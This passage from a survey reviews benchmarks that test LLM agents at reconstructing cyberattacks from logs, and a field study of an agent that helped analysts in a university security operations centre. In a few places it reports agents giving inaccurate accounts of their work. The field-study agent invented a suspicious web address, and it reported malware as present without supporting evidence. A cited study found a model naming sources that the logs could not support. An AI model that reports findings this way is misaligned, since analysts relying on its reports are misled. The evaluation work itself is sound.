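DiagChain has 69 cases, made from 23 recorded attacks in three versions each. Thirteen of the attacks are on Linux systems, eight are the ExCyTIn-Bench incidents, and two are the separate days of a simulated attack by the group APT29 on Windows machines. The reference solutions have 849 steps in total, about two-thirds of them from ExCyTIn-Bench.

Of the three versions, the clean one has only the core evidence of the attack, the noisy one adds some other activity, and the raw one adds a wider selection of the original logs. For one attack on GeoServer, a program that publishes maps, they contain 2, 14 and 258 records. Even the raw versions are small. The 69 cases average 186 records, and an agent can retrieve 32 with a single search, so DiagChain mainly tests what an agent does with evidence it can easily retrieve.

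The agent has up to 15 turns and keeps a draft of the chain, which it can revise after each search. Five measures then score the result:

- **Retrieval** is the share of reference steps for which the agent saw at least one supporting record.
- **Grouping** is an F1 score for whether records of the same step end up together. An agent that put the click on the link and the copying to the payroll server into one step would lose precision, and one that split a single logon into three steps would lose recall.
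- **Ordering** is the share of pairs of steps that the agent put in the right order, counting only steps that match one in the reference.
- **Grounding** is an F1 score for how closely the records cited for each matched step agree with the reference.
- **The attribution gap** is the share of relevant evidence that the agent saw but left out of its final chain. Lower is better.

The measures need to be read together. Llama 4 Scout retrieved evidence for all 11 steps of one attack but submitted a chain with only one step. It scored 100% on ordering because a single matched step cannot be out of order, but its attribution gap was 91%.

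### Where the reconstructions fail

The researchers classify each reference step by the first stage at which the agent failed. A step counts as completed if the agent found some evidence for it, cited all the evidence it had found, and put the step in the right order. The table shows the results for all 849 steps. Its six configurations cover five models, because GLM-5.2 appears both with and without extended reasoning.

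| Model | Evidence not found | Found but unused | Only partly cited | Out of order | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 5.8% | 9.2% | 30.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.2 (thinking) | 16.6% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 40.8% | 28.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.4% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.6% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 33.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.4% | 39.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 19.7% | 43.6% | 7.2% | 18.0% | 11.5% |

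The most common failure of the two smaller models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 4 Scout, is leaving out evidence they have already seen. The larger models use most of what they find, but most often fail by putting steps in the wrong order.

The ordering rule is harsh because a step fails if it is out of order with even one other step. In the clean version of the hijacked-mailbox attack, GPT-5.5 found and cited the evidence for all nine steps. Its only mistake was to put a password spray (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) third instead of fifth, ahead of two suspicious sign-ins. That reverses 2 of the 36 pairs of steps, so the ordering score is 94.4%. But those two pairs include three steps, which all fail, so GPT-5.5 completed only six of the nine.

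The effect grows with the length of the chain. If an agent put 27 steps in perfect order but moved the last one to the front, it would still have 92.6% of the pairs right but complete none of the steps. Chains of at least 16 steps account for 576 of the 849 steps in DiagChain. On these chains, GPT-5.5's ordering score averaged 90–97%, depending on the noise, while 37.8% of its steps failed for being out of order. Larger models' ordering mistakes are probably smaller than the table suggests.

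Some of them may not be mistakes. An analyst could reasonably prefer GPT-5.5's account of the mailbox attack, since attackers usually guess a password before they sign in with it. The reference order is chronological, and the researchers caution that it doesn't establish what caused what. *CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for finding the steps of an attack and a separate, stricter one for their order and causes.

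The rule also hides the effect of noise. GPT-5.5 missed the evidence for 7.8% of steps in the clean version and 22.6% in the raw version, yet it completed about the same share of steps in both (38.2% and 38.9%). A step can't be out of order if the agent never finds it, so in the raw version more steps failed for missing evidence and fewer failed for being out of order.

Giving an agent more records to read improves retrieval but doesn't close the attribution gap. In tests of GLM-5.2 on 24 cases, doubling the number of records per search from 32 to 64 raised retrieval from 73.6% to 84.7%, but it also widened the attribution gap from 11.6% to 21.4%. Better organisation seems to help more. On 12 cases, the researchers compared the full system, which keeps a running draft and checks for unsupported steps, with a version that could only search. The full system retrieved slightly less, but it cut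 the attribution gap from 30.6% to 5.4% and raised ordering from 76.4% to 94.3%. Twelve cases are too few for an exact estimate, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

DiagChain also has a strict citation rule. The malicious request to GeoServer appears twice in the logs because they include a mirrored copy of the network traffic. An agent that sees both records but cites only one fails the step, although either record would satisfy an analyst. This kind of failure is common on short chains, where GPT-5.5 only partly cited the evidence for 48.3% of steps. A fairer rule would pass a step if the cited records are enough to prove it.

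### What counts as enough evidence

Citations matter because a model can give a correct answer that its evidence doesn't support. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to use the logs of other AI agents to reconstruct what those agents had done. In 28 cases, the logs lacked the information needed to link a citation to its source. Anthropic's Sonnet still named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers matched the reference.

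APTInvestBench checks the evidence for each claim. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled attacker, often working for a government, who tries to stay inside a network for a long time. Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind SecRespond, turned published reports on such attackers into 56 simulated attacks. A program then generated 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belong to an attack. The main study uses ten of the 56 attacks.

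The agent starts with three alerts, one from the attack and two from ordinary activity, but doesn't know which is which. It must run a supplied query for each alert, then it chooses its own searches. Its report lists the attacker's activities with their times, the entities involved and the records that support them. It can cite only records that its searches returned. Guesses go in a separate section, where they receive no credit.

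To score a report, Wang and colleagues wrote a rule for each attacker action that sets out what the records must show. Any set of records that satisfies the rule is sufficient. One action comes from an attack by the group APT27, in which the file error2.aspx appears on a web server. The agent has to show which program created it, and this takes two records:

1. A file record shows that error2.aspx appeared, but it identifies the creator only by a process identifier.
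2. A process record shows that this identifier belongs to w3wp.exe, part of Microsoft's web server software.

An agent needs both the file record and the process record to prove that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx, because only the process record contains the program's name and only the file record contains the file's. It would need more evidence to claim that the file was malicious or that a particular web request caused it to appear.

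With full logs, 70.1% of the provable actions need at least two records to prove, and 63.4% can be proved by more than one set of records. In the payroll case, the server's records and a network sensor's records might each be enough to prove that the laptop connected to the server. An agent that cited either would get full credit.

Sometimes the relationship between the cited records matters more than their number. To show that a program contacted an outside server at regular intervals, an agent must cite at least three contacts, and the longest gap between them can be at most twice the shortest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro cited three contacts with gaps of about 8,945 and 2,184 seconds, a ratio of 4.1, and got no credit. Its searches had also returned three contacts with gaps of about 4,457 and 3,569 seconds, which would have satisfied the rule.

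This design partly protects against memorised answers, which made the scores on Boss of the SOC hard to interpret. Training on the original report on APT27 may help a model decide what to look for, but the model still has to find and cite the records in these logs.

### Missing logs, missed evidence and missing citations

A report can fail to prove an action because the logs don't contain the evidence, because the agent didn't retrieve it, or because the agent retrieved it and didn't cite it. Wang and colleagues distinguish these cases by applying the same rule three times, to the available logs, to the records that the searches returned and to the records cited in the report. This gives four counts:

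- N is the number of attacker actions in the reference.
- R is the number that the available logs could prove. Wang and colleagues call these actions recoverable.
- O is the number for which the agent retrieved sufficient evidence.
- K is the number for which its report cites sufficient evidence.

The share of the whole attack that the report proves is then

K/N = (R/N) × (O/R) × (K/O).

Suppose the payroll attack had ten actions. The logs could prove eight, the agent retrieved sufficient evidence for six, and its report cited sufficient evidence for three. Then

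3/10 = (8/10) × (6/8) × (3/6) = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Better logging could raise the first factor, better searching the second, and better reporting the third. The benchmark's main score is K/R, here 3/8 or 37.5%. This score doesn't penalise the agent when logs are missing.

A report can have a high K/R and still miss most of the attack. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro had only network logs for an attack with six actions, it proved both actions that those logs could show. Its K/R was 100%, but its report was missing the other four actions.

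Two investigations of another attack, called Spyder, show why the factors are worth separating.

| Agent | Available logs | N | R | O | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Network only | 10 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Full | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

Both agents retrieved sufficient evidence for six actions, but GPT-5.6-Sol cited it for all six and MiniMax-M3 for only one. A single search by MiniMax-M3 had returned 22 records with complete evidence for the other five, so more searching would not have fixed its report.

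GPT-5.6-Sol also avoided claims that its logs couldn't support. It had no records of programs running on the machines, so it didn't claim to have identified which program made the connections. It listed data theft as a hypothesis.

### How much the agents found and cited

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents. They varied the logs in seven ways, for example by removing network records or shortening the period the logs covered. On average, the agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of recoverable actions and cited it for 25.0%.

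| Model | Evidence retrieved (O/R) | Retrieved evidence cited (K/O) | Evidence cited (K/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 63.8% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 71.4% | 41.4% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 52.5% | 56.8% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 49.6% | 55.8% | 27.7% |
| Four earlier MiniMax models | 18.3–29.1% | 20.4–33.3% | 4.0–9.7% |

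Four early models from one developer lower the averages. The other agents retrieved sufficient evidence for about 57% of actions on average and cited it for about 36%.

With full logs, the supplied queries return sufficient evidence for 10 of the 61 recoverable actions (16.4%). After their own investigations, MiniMax-M3 had evidence for 36 actions (59.0%) and GPT-6-Astra for 49 (80.3%). In their reports, however, GPT-6-Astra cited sufficient evidence for 31 actions and MiniMax-M3 for 28, so GPT-6-Astra's lead shrank from 13 actions in the search to three in the report.

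Agents sometimes dropped even the evidence from the supplied queries. Across the seven conditions, GPT-6-Astra's reports did not support 22.5% of the actions that its lead queries had already proved. For the four earlier MiniMax models, the figure was at least 75%.

The agents cited sufficient evidence 42.8% of the time when an action needed only one record, but 11.6% of the time when they had to combine two. The drop was already large at the search stage, from 60.1% to 28.1%. Analysts routinely link a file to the program that created it, so this difficulty with combining records is a serious weakness.

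Few reports came close to covering a whole attack. In the 43 cases with at least three recoverable actions, GPT-6-Astra proved at least one action 95.3% of the time and at least half of them 44.2% of the time. Only GPT-5.6-Sol proved every action in a case, and it did so in two cases.

The agents did much better at ordering the actions they had found. Across all logging conditions, the reference contains 208 pairs of actions where one should come before the other. GPT-6-Astra's reports included both actions, with evidence, for only 41 of these pairs, but the times it gave put 40 of them in the right order. GPT-5.5, the best model in DiagChain, got 30 of 31 right. This supports the view that DiagChain's step count exaggerates the problem with order. In APTInvestBench, missing actions are a bigger problem for the timeline than wrong order.

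### Is the citation score too strict?

Some of the failures are technical. When GPT-6-Astra investigated the APT27 attack with full logs, it retrieved, using 22 operations, enough evidence for all 13 actions, but it cited enough for ten. For one of the other three, it put a necessary record in an entity's description, where the record didn't count. For the remaining two, it left out records showing that a program had stopped running. An analyst would probably still have found the report useful.

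But strict scoring rules explain only part of the low scores. Wang and colleagues rescored the reports, giving credit for an action if the report cited any relevant record, even one that didn't prove the action by itself. GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4% to 50.7%, and the four earlier MiniMax models stayed below 15%. For 80.3% of the actions that GPT-6-Astra could have proved with its search results but didn't, its report cited none of the relevant records.

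The reason the agents left them out is less clear. The benchmark counts a record as retrieved if a search returned its identifier, even if the agent saw only a shortened preview. Wang and colleagues checked 38 omissions by MiniMax-M3 in an earlier set of runs and confirmed that the full evidence had appeared in the output for 25. For the other 13, the agent may have seen less of the evidence than the retrieval count suggests.

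In other respects the scoring is lenient. It pools all the citations attached to activities in a report and checks whether they include a sufficient set for each action, but it doesn't check whether the agent's description is accurate. One report on APT27 claimed that a program made contact every ten minutes, but the two connections it cited were almost 75 minutes apart. That mismatch would not lower the agent's score.

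The scoring also doesn't penalize agents for citing too much. Wang and colleagues ran MiniMax-M3 in four agent programs. Ref-ReAct, a simple program that scored highest, cited 15 records for every action it proved, about twice as many as the others. When the researchers randomly cut all four programs' reports to the same number of citations for each case, Ref-ReAct's expected score fell from 32.3% to 14.2%, the lowest of the four. An analyst who has to check every citation might prefer one of the reports with fewer citations.

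Citing many records is not enough to earn a high score, however. If Codex had cited the same number of records at random from its search results, it would have scored about 2% instead of 29.6%.

### Taking away the network logs

Organisations keep different logs, so an agent that works well in one organisation may do worse in another. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the network sensor records and kept those from the machines. The remaining logs still contained enough evidence to prove 85.3% of the actions, compared with 97.3% for the full logs.

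To be fair, the comparison included only actions that could be proved from each set of logs. This left 41 actions from six attacks, or 451 results across the eleven models.

| | Proved without network logs | Not proved without network logs |
|---|---|---|
| Proved with full logs | 80 | 44 |
| Not proved with full logs | 37 | 290 |

With full logs, the agents' reports proved 124 of the 451 actions (27.5%). Without network logs, they proved 117 (25.9%), a drop of only 1.6 percentage points. But they no longer proved 44 of the original 124 (35.5%), and they proved 37 others that they had not proved with full logs.

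Two reports can have the same score but lead to different repairs, for example if one proves that the attacker reached the payroll server and the other proves how the program got onto the laptop. A security team that looked only at the average score would miss this and conclude that the network logs made little difference.

In 32 of the 44 losses, the agent did not retrieve sufficient evidence without the network logs. In the other 12, it retrieved the evidence but did not cite it.

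One of the APT27 runs shows how an agent can miss evidence that is still in the logs. With full logs, MiniMax-M3 in Ref-ReAct searched the machine's records and retrieved the two proving that w3wp.exe created error2.aspx. When the network logs were removed, both records remained, but the agent queried a web-access log that was no longer available and never retrieved either record. The agent had a list of the available logs, so it could have known that the query was pointless. A program could also reject such a query and return a list of the available logs, which would at least prevent the agent from mistaking a missing log for an absence of activity.

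### How much could be chance?

An agent can investigate the same case twice and produce different reports from the same logs. Suppose it has a 65% chance of proving a particular action on each attempt. Across many such actions, about 35% of those proved in the first report would be missing from the second, while newly proved actions would keep the average success rate the same. Wang and colleagues found a pattern close to this.

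The analysis uses one run per agent for each case and condition. The reported ranges show how the results might change with a different mix of attacks, but not how much they would change if an agent repeated the same investigation. The 35.5% therefore can't all be attributed to missing logs.

Another of their experiments, which removed only background records and left the evidence for a selected action in place, gives a rough idea of the effect of chance. The agents still lost support for about a quarter of the actions they had previously proved.

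| | Network logs removed | Some background records removed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions proved with full logs | 124 | 81 |
| Lost | 44 (35.5%) | 21 (25.9%) |
| Lost because the agent didn't retrieve the evidence | 32 (25.8%) | 5 (6.2%) |
| Lost because the agent retrieved it but didn't cite it | 12 (9.7%) | 16 (19.8%) |
| Gained | 37 | 10 |

If the second column mostly reflects ordinary variation between runs, that variation could explain much of the 35.5%. It would not easily explain the losses in retrieval, which were four times as common when the network logs were missing, so removing those logs probably did disrupt the agents' searches. The comparison is only approximate, because the two experiments cover somewhat different attacks and actions, and removing background records can also change what a search returns.

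The disruption also varied by model. MiniMax-M2.7, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accounted for 25 of the 32 retrieval losses, and the five GPT models together for six. GPT-6-Astra lost support for only 1 of the 20 actions it had proved and gained support for five others. The 35.5% average is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the strongest model.

The case for a real effect is stronger for MiniMax-M3, because its results got worse in all four agent programs. Together, these runs lost support for 60 actions and gained it for only five. Luck may still have played a part, because each comparison reuses the same runs with full logs, and an unusually good set of those runs would make every other condition look worse. For example, Ref-ReAct lost support for 14 actions and gained none when only background records were missing.

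The small number of attacks adds uncertainty. The main study's ten attacks contain 76 actions, and only six attacks contribute to the eleven-model comparison with and without network logs. When Wang and colleagues used every suitable pair of runs for each model, instead of only the cases that all eleven shared, the average drop grew from 1.6 to 5.3 points. Testing the other 46 attacks would show whether the results hold more widely, but measuring how much an agent's report changes by chance would require repeated runs on the same logs.

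## Searching raw logs without a starting alert

Nearly all the agents described so far began with an alert or a question. Even in APTInvestBench, where Wang and colleagues mixed one real lead with two false ones, the agent had specific records to check first. Threat hunters, who look for intruders that no alert has flagged, start from a hypothesis about what an attacker might do. Few of the systems surveyed in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) work this way.

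Suppose nobody had received an alert about the payroll clerk. A hunter would have to guess what an attack might look like, for example that someone with a stolen password would sign in from a new country, and then search the whole company's sign-ins for it. The search might return sixty accounts, mostly of people who are travelling or using a VPN. With the alert, the analyst started from one account, one address and one time, and had a reason to keep looking. If all sixty accounts are harmless, the hunter can't tell whether the company is safe or the guess was wrong.

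Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables from ExCyTIn-Bench, but the questions still describe what to look for, so the test doesn't recreate a search without a starting alert. A better test would give the agent only the logs.

### Recorded attacks in a large database

Chona, Kozlov and Kumar built a test of this kind in *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (2026). Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOCs. The attacks come from Security Datasets, a public collection of recordings to which Microsoft has contributed logs of its own attack simulations. The test uses 106 attack procedures, each a specific way of carrying out a technique, such as a particular command that copies passwords from a computer's memory.

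A program combines the recordings into campaigns, shifts their times and replaces the names of machines and other entities, so an agent can't rely on names it has memorised. Each campaign becomes a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The agent searches it with SQL queries and has to submit the exact time of every malicious event.

It is a little unclear how much the agent knows at the start. Chona and colleagues write that it gets no guided questions or hints, but Black Hat MEA mentions a threat briefing. A general briefing about attackers would tell the agent no more than a human hunter usually knows, but one that named the techniques in the campaign would give it some of the information an alert provides.

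The databases are also easier to work with than many real logs. In a 2026 survey of threat hunters by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 50% named data quality as a barrier, compared with 45% who named skilled staff and 42% who named budget (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half of threat hunters say bad data is their biggest problem*). On the other hand, a hunter with only Windows logs would have no email records, so they would probably never learn how the clerk's password was exposed.

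### Results from April 2026

Chona and colleagues tested five models on 26 campaigns and published the results on 23 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, flagging 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all.

A model passes if its recall is at least 50% on every ATT&CK tactic, which Chona and colleagues consider the minimum for letting an agent work in a SOC unsupervised. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not reach 50% on any tactic.

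Five days later, Simbian announced results for eleven models, none of which passed. Claude Opus 4.6 still led, now with 4.49% of the events. The eleven included Claude Opus 4.7, according to MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, so the newer Opus model did worse than the older one.

Simbian does not appear to have published a later leaderboard, so both sets of results cover only models from April 2026 or earlier. A current model could do much better. GPT-6-Astra, for instance, led APTInvestBench in September but has no published score on this test.

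The announcement also gives a much more favorable figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic. To pass, a model must reach 50% on every tactic, but MSSP Alert, which reports both this figure and the 4.49%, compares the 46% average with the pass mark. *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63% on its best tactic, resource development (preparing accounts, servers and tools for an attack), but only 25% on collection (gathering data to steal).

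### Understanding an attack but flagging few events

The 3.8% is event-level recall, the number of malicious events the agent flags divided by the total number of malicious events in the database. One action by an attacker can produce hundreds of events, so an agent can understand the attack well and still have very low recall.

Suppose the payroll attack left 500 malicious events in the Windows logs. An agent finds every step and submits a few examples of each:

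| Step | Malicious events | Events flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts on the laptop | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| It contacts the outside address again and again | 240 | 3 | 1% |
| The clerk's account logs on to the payroll server | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| A copy of the program appears on the server | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| The copy runs and opens payroll files | 250 | 3 | 1% |
| Total | 500 | 10 | 2% |

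The agent found all five steps, and a SOC could use its findings to disconnect both machines, but its event-level recall is 2%. Its recall averages 27% across the five steps, because the small steps count as much as the large ones. Submitting the other 237 connections to the outside address would raise event-level recall to 49% without adding any new information about the attack.

Another agent could get the same 2% event-level score from a much worse investigation, flagging ten of the connections but missing the payroll server entirely. The score therefore needs to appear beside a measure of how many steps the agent found.

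Averaging by tactic probably explains part of the gap between 4.49% and 46%, but not all of it. If both figures weighted every event equally, overall recall could not be lower than recall on the worst tactic, which Jacobs's account implies was 25%. Overall recall was only 4.49%, so the tactic scores must use different weights or count something other than single events, perhaps techniques for which the agent flagged at least one event. Simbian's announcement doesn't explain the calculation.

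GPT-5's results also suggest that the two measures track different things. According to Black Hat MEA, GPT-5 found 2.24% of the events, half as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but its average per tactic was 17%, about a third of Claude Opus 4.6's. The extra events that Claude Opus 4.6 found seem to have been spread over more of the attack.

Scores look very different when researchers count whole attacks or scenarios. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, detected 45 of 51 abnormal scenarios (88.2% recall), while the SIEM Wazuh detected 31.4%. Llama's recall is far higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 3.8%, but that doesn't mean Llama is better at hunting for attacks, because the researchers used it to classify logs, not to search a large database for an attack.

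### Labels from detection rules

Chona and colleagues derived the list of malicious events from detection rules written in Sigma, an open format for such rules. This makes the scoring repeatable, and nobody has to label 100,000 records by hand or trust an LLM judge.

It also means that an event counts only if a rule covers it. If the program on the payroll server copied salary records in a way that no rule matched, an agent that flagged the copying would get no credit for the most important event in the attack. A rule can also match an administrator's harmless command. An agent that correctly ignored that command would lose recall, unless the researchers had removed the command from the list.

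The labels don't suit threat hunting well, because threat hunting is meant to find what the rules miss. A SOC running the same rules would have received alerts about these events, and a simple program applying those rules would presumably score close to 100%. The test is still useful, because an agent that can't find activity that existing rules detect is unlikely to do better on activity they miss. But a high score would not show that an agent could find a new kind of attack.

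Wang and colleagues avoided this problem in SecRespond by having experts write the checkpoints. On each of the ten machines, each of the 23 models missed at least one problem or failed to plan a repair for it.

### Limited queries, unlimited flags?

Each hunt has a budget of 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA. If each query returned 100 records, the agent would see at most 5,000, or 5% of a 100,000-record database. An agent can cover more records by having the database count and group them, and one well-chosen query could list every connection to the outside address. But the agent would still have to submit the times explicitly, and its answer would be long if there were hundreds of them.

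Jacobs reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro levelled off at around 2%, often because the agent treated the investigation as finished, so the query budget can't fully explain the low scores. In the payroll example, such an agent might find the program on the laptop, write a sensible summary and never search for the copy on the server. More queries would not help it unless something also prompted it to continue.

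Recall also doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent that flagged every record in the database would meet Chona and colleagues' pass mark. Limiting the number of flags would prevent this, but it would also lower the maximum score for any attack with more malicious events than the limit.

Canale has a better way to evaluate automatic detectors. The study ranks each detector's alerts by how suspicious they are and measures the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed 1, 10 or 100 a day. In Canale's simulated company, detectors that relied on single signals found many attacks only when allowed hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day. Methods that combined several signals found most of the attacks they detected with no more than ten false alarms a day. The same approach could work for agents if each one ranked the events it flagged.

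Canale's results also show that a good score on simulated logs may not carry over to other logs. On logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no identity tables, the same methods found almost nothing within the limit on false alarms.

### Does the software around the model matter more?

Simbian concludes that models need a sophisticated "harness", meaning software that gives the agent information about the organisation and keeps the investigation on track. Jacobs reports that the harness matters more than the choice of model. This is plausible, particularly for agents that stop too early, but the April results can't establish it. All eleven models ran in the same simple ReAct loop, so the test didn't compare harnesses.

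Simbian, which sells a harness, says it has achieved 95% accuracy in customers' environments and cites this as evidence for harnesses. It doesn't define accuracy, which is a poor measure where real attacks are rare, and the figure isn't comparable with 3.8% recall.

### Guiding the model through a set of tasks

CyberTeam, introduced in *Benchmarking LLMs in an Embodied Environment for Blue Team Threat Hunting* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tests whether more structure helps. It divides the work into 30 tasks in four stages. The model first identifies the threat and who is behind it, then analyses what the attacker did, then judges how urgent the threat is, and finally recommends a response. Nine functions help with these tasks, for example by extracting names from text or looking up security advisories.

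Most of the hunting is done before the model starts, although Liu and colleagues call this task threat hunting. Their example input is a written account of an attack in which a machine received a malicious attachment, ran a hidden script and contacted the attacker's server. In the payroll case, the model would read that a program had spread from the laptop to the server, then have to extract the names and suggest what to do, whereas an agent in the Cyber Defense Benchmark would first have to discover the spread.

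The 2026 version, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (Meng, Tang and colleagues), compared the guided process with four ordinary prompts. Two gave the model worked examples, one told it to reason step by step, and one had it explore several lines of reasoning. For each task, the table shows the guided result and the best result from an ordinary prompt, for GPT-5.1 and Lily, a small cybersecurity model. The measures differ from task to task.

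| Task | GPT-5.1, best prompt | GPT-5.1, guided | Lily 7B, best prompt | Lily 7B, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a response procedure | 90.5 | 92.7 | 51.6 | 67.2 |
| Adjust security settings | 86.9 | 91.0 | 66.7 | 74.2 |
| Write code to fix a flaw | 77.6 | 88.7 | 25.3 | 29.7 |
| Suggest a repair tool | 91.4 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 69.1 |
| Find relevant advisories | 85.5 | 93.6 | 49.5 | 73.4 |

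Guidance improved the scores of all eleven models on all five tasks. GPT-5.1 gained about 6 points on average and Lily about 13. Meng and colleagues report that, among the earlier tasks, GPT-5.1 gained more than 20% on reconstructing the order of events and less on tasks that don't depend on previous steps.

Some of the improvement probably comes from extra information. In one example, GPT-5.1 with an ordinary prompt gave generic advice about LockBit ransomware, such as isolating the affected machines. With guidance, it retrieved a government advisory on it and gave more specific advice. All five tasks in the table use this kind of retrieval, so the gains can't be credited to the order of the tasks alone.

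The published scores also need checking. In all 25 comparisons in the main results, Llama 4 Scout scores exactly 10.0 points below Llama 3.1 405B, which separate tests would almost never produce. Grok 4.1's scores are given in the paper's text as more than 90% on response procedures and 92% on advisories, but in its table as 85.9% and 81.6%.

Guidance could help or hinder an agent searching raw logs. A checklist might prompt an agent that had found the program on the laptop to look for other infected machines before it stopped. But the agent might also stop once it finished the checklist, as GLM-5.1 seems to have done in SecRespond when it reached the end of its written guide. Running the Cyber Defense Benchmark with and without a checklist would show which effect is stronger.

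## Agents in working security operations centres

All the tests so far used recorded or staged attacks with known answers. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the Companion, an agent that worked on live alerts in a large university's SOC. Two of the researchers, both PhD students, worked there as tier-1 analysts for about fourteen months. They noticed that analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another, so they built the Companion to do the copying.

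### How the Companion handles a ticket

An analyst gives the Companion a ticket number, and a typical run then goes as follows:

1. The agent retrieves the ticket and looks up any outside addresses or domains in services that rate their reputation.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted them.
3. It identifies the machine from the records of who had which network address at the time, then finds the owner in the university's device register.
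4. It drafts a report in the SOC's usual format, with an assessment and a recommendation.

The analyst can question the draft, ask for more searches or ignore it, and is still responsible for closing the ticket. The agent mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model small enough to run on a single machine inside the SOC, so no sensitive data left the university. It could only call a fixed set of functions that read data, so it had no way to disconnect a server, though a bad run could still waste an analyst's time.

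The other analysts could use the Companion from 29 April 2026. Use was voluntary, and the managers limited it to experienced staff. By 31 July, six analysts had used it on 108 tickets, and three of the six accounted for 100 of those tickets.

### Where the analysts disagreed

The analyst's final verdict matched the Companion's draft on 72 of the 108 tickets (67%). The counts in the table are calculated from the figures that Banstola and colleagues report.

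| Companion's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Most of the disagreement came from the Companion's caution. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 were about connections to Cloudflare tunnels, which make an internal machine reachable from outside. Attackers use these tunnels, but students also use them for their own projects. The analysts knew that such tunnels were ordinary on this network, but the Companion had no way to find this out with its tools.

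The two sides contradicted each other outright on seven tickets, and the researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that reports a visitor's internet address, which some password-stealing programs also do. The alert linked to a page about one such program as background reading. The Companion reported the program as if it were on the machine, despite finding no matching activity there. The other six were matters of judgement, and in four of them the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

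The Companion also once invented a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. On 12 other tickets, its tools failed to identify a device, a user or the content of some traffic, and the analyst had to fill in the missing information by hand.

The top row of the table is the hardest to interpret. Analysts agreed with all 38 drafts that had a benign verdict, but they had read each draft before deciding, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the drafts were right. The Companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have checked less carefully after reading that an alert was harmless.

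### Screenshots and personal instructions

At first, hardly anyone used the Companion. It reported its lookups as text, and analysts couldn't tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search, which one analyst insisted on doing. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts and found similar concerns elsewhere. Security staff used language models widely but worried about their reliability and the need to verify their output.

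On 28 May, the researchers added screenshots of the pages behind each lookup, which analysts already attached to their own reports. Only three of the 108 tickets date from before this change. Analysts used the Companion on about 1% of the SOC's tickets in the first four of the fifteen weeks that the researchers tracked, and on 48% in the last four. Other changes and the analysts' work shifts also affected these figures, but the researchers saw analysts' attitudes change most when the screenshots were added.

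A screenshot proves that a lookup took place but doesn't prove that it was relevant. In the Windows machine case, the Companion looked up the password-stealing program on VirusTotal. A genuine screenshot of that page would show that the file was malicious, but not whether it was on the machine.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's instructions to suit their own routines. To measure the effect, Banstola and colleagues compared the wording of each draft with that of the final report. The median similarity was 69.8% under the original instructions and 98.2% under instructions that analysts had written themselves. These scores partly reflect style, since the median was 94.2% when the researchers changed only the default report's layout and kept the same investigation steps. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because it mentioned the same machines and addresses.

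Analysts reused at least some of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets. They were less willing to adopt its advice, and on 34 tickets they changed the recommended action to no action. On 26 tickets, they deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty and closed the case as benign. They may have had good reasons, as with the Cloudflare tunnels. But unless the analyst records the reason, anyone who reopens the ticket later will see a confident verdict and won't know there was any doubt.

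### Did it save time?

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three main users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long each ticket took with the Companion, but relied on the analysts' estimates of how long tickets took by hand.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median with the Companion | Own estimate by hand | Saving the analyst reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
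| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour if unfamiliar | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes per ticket |

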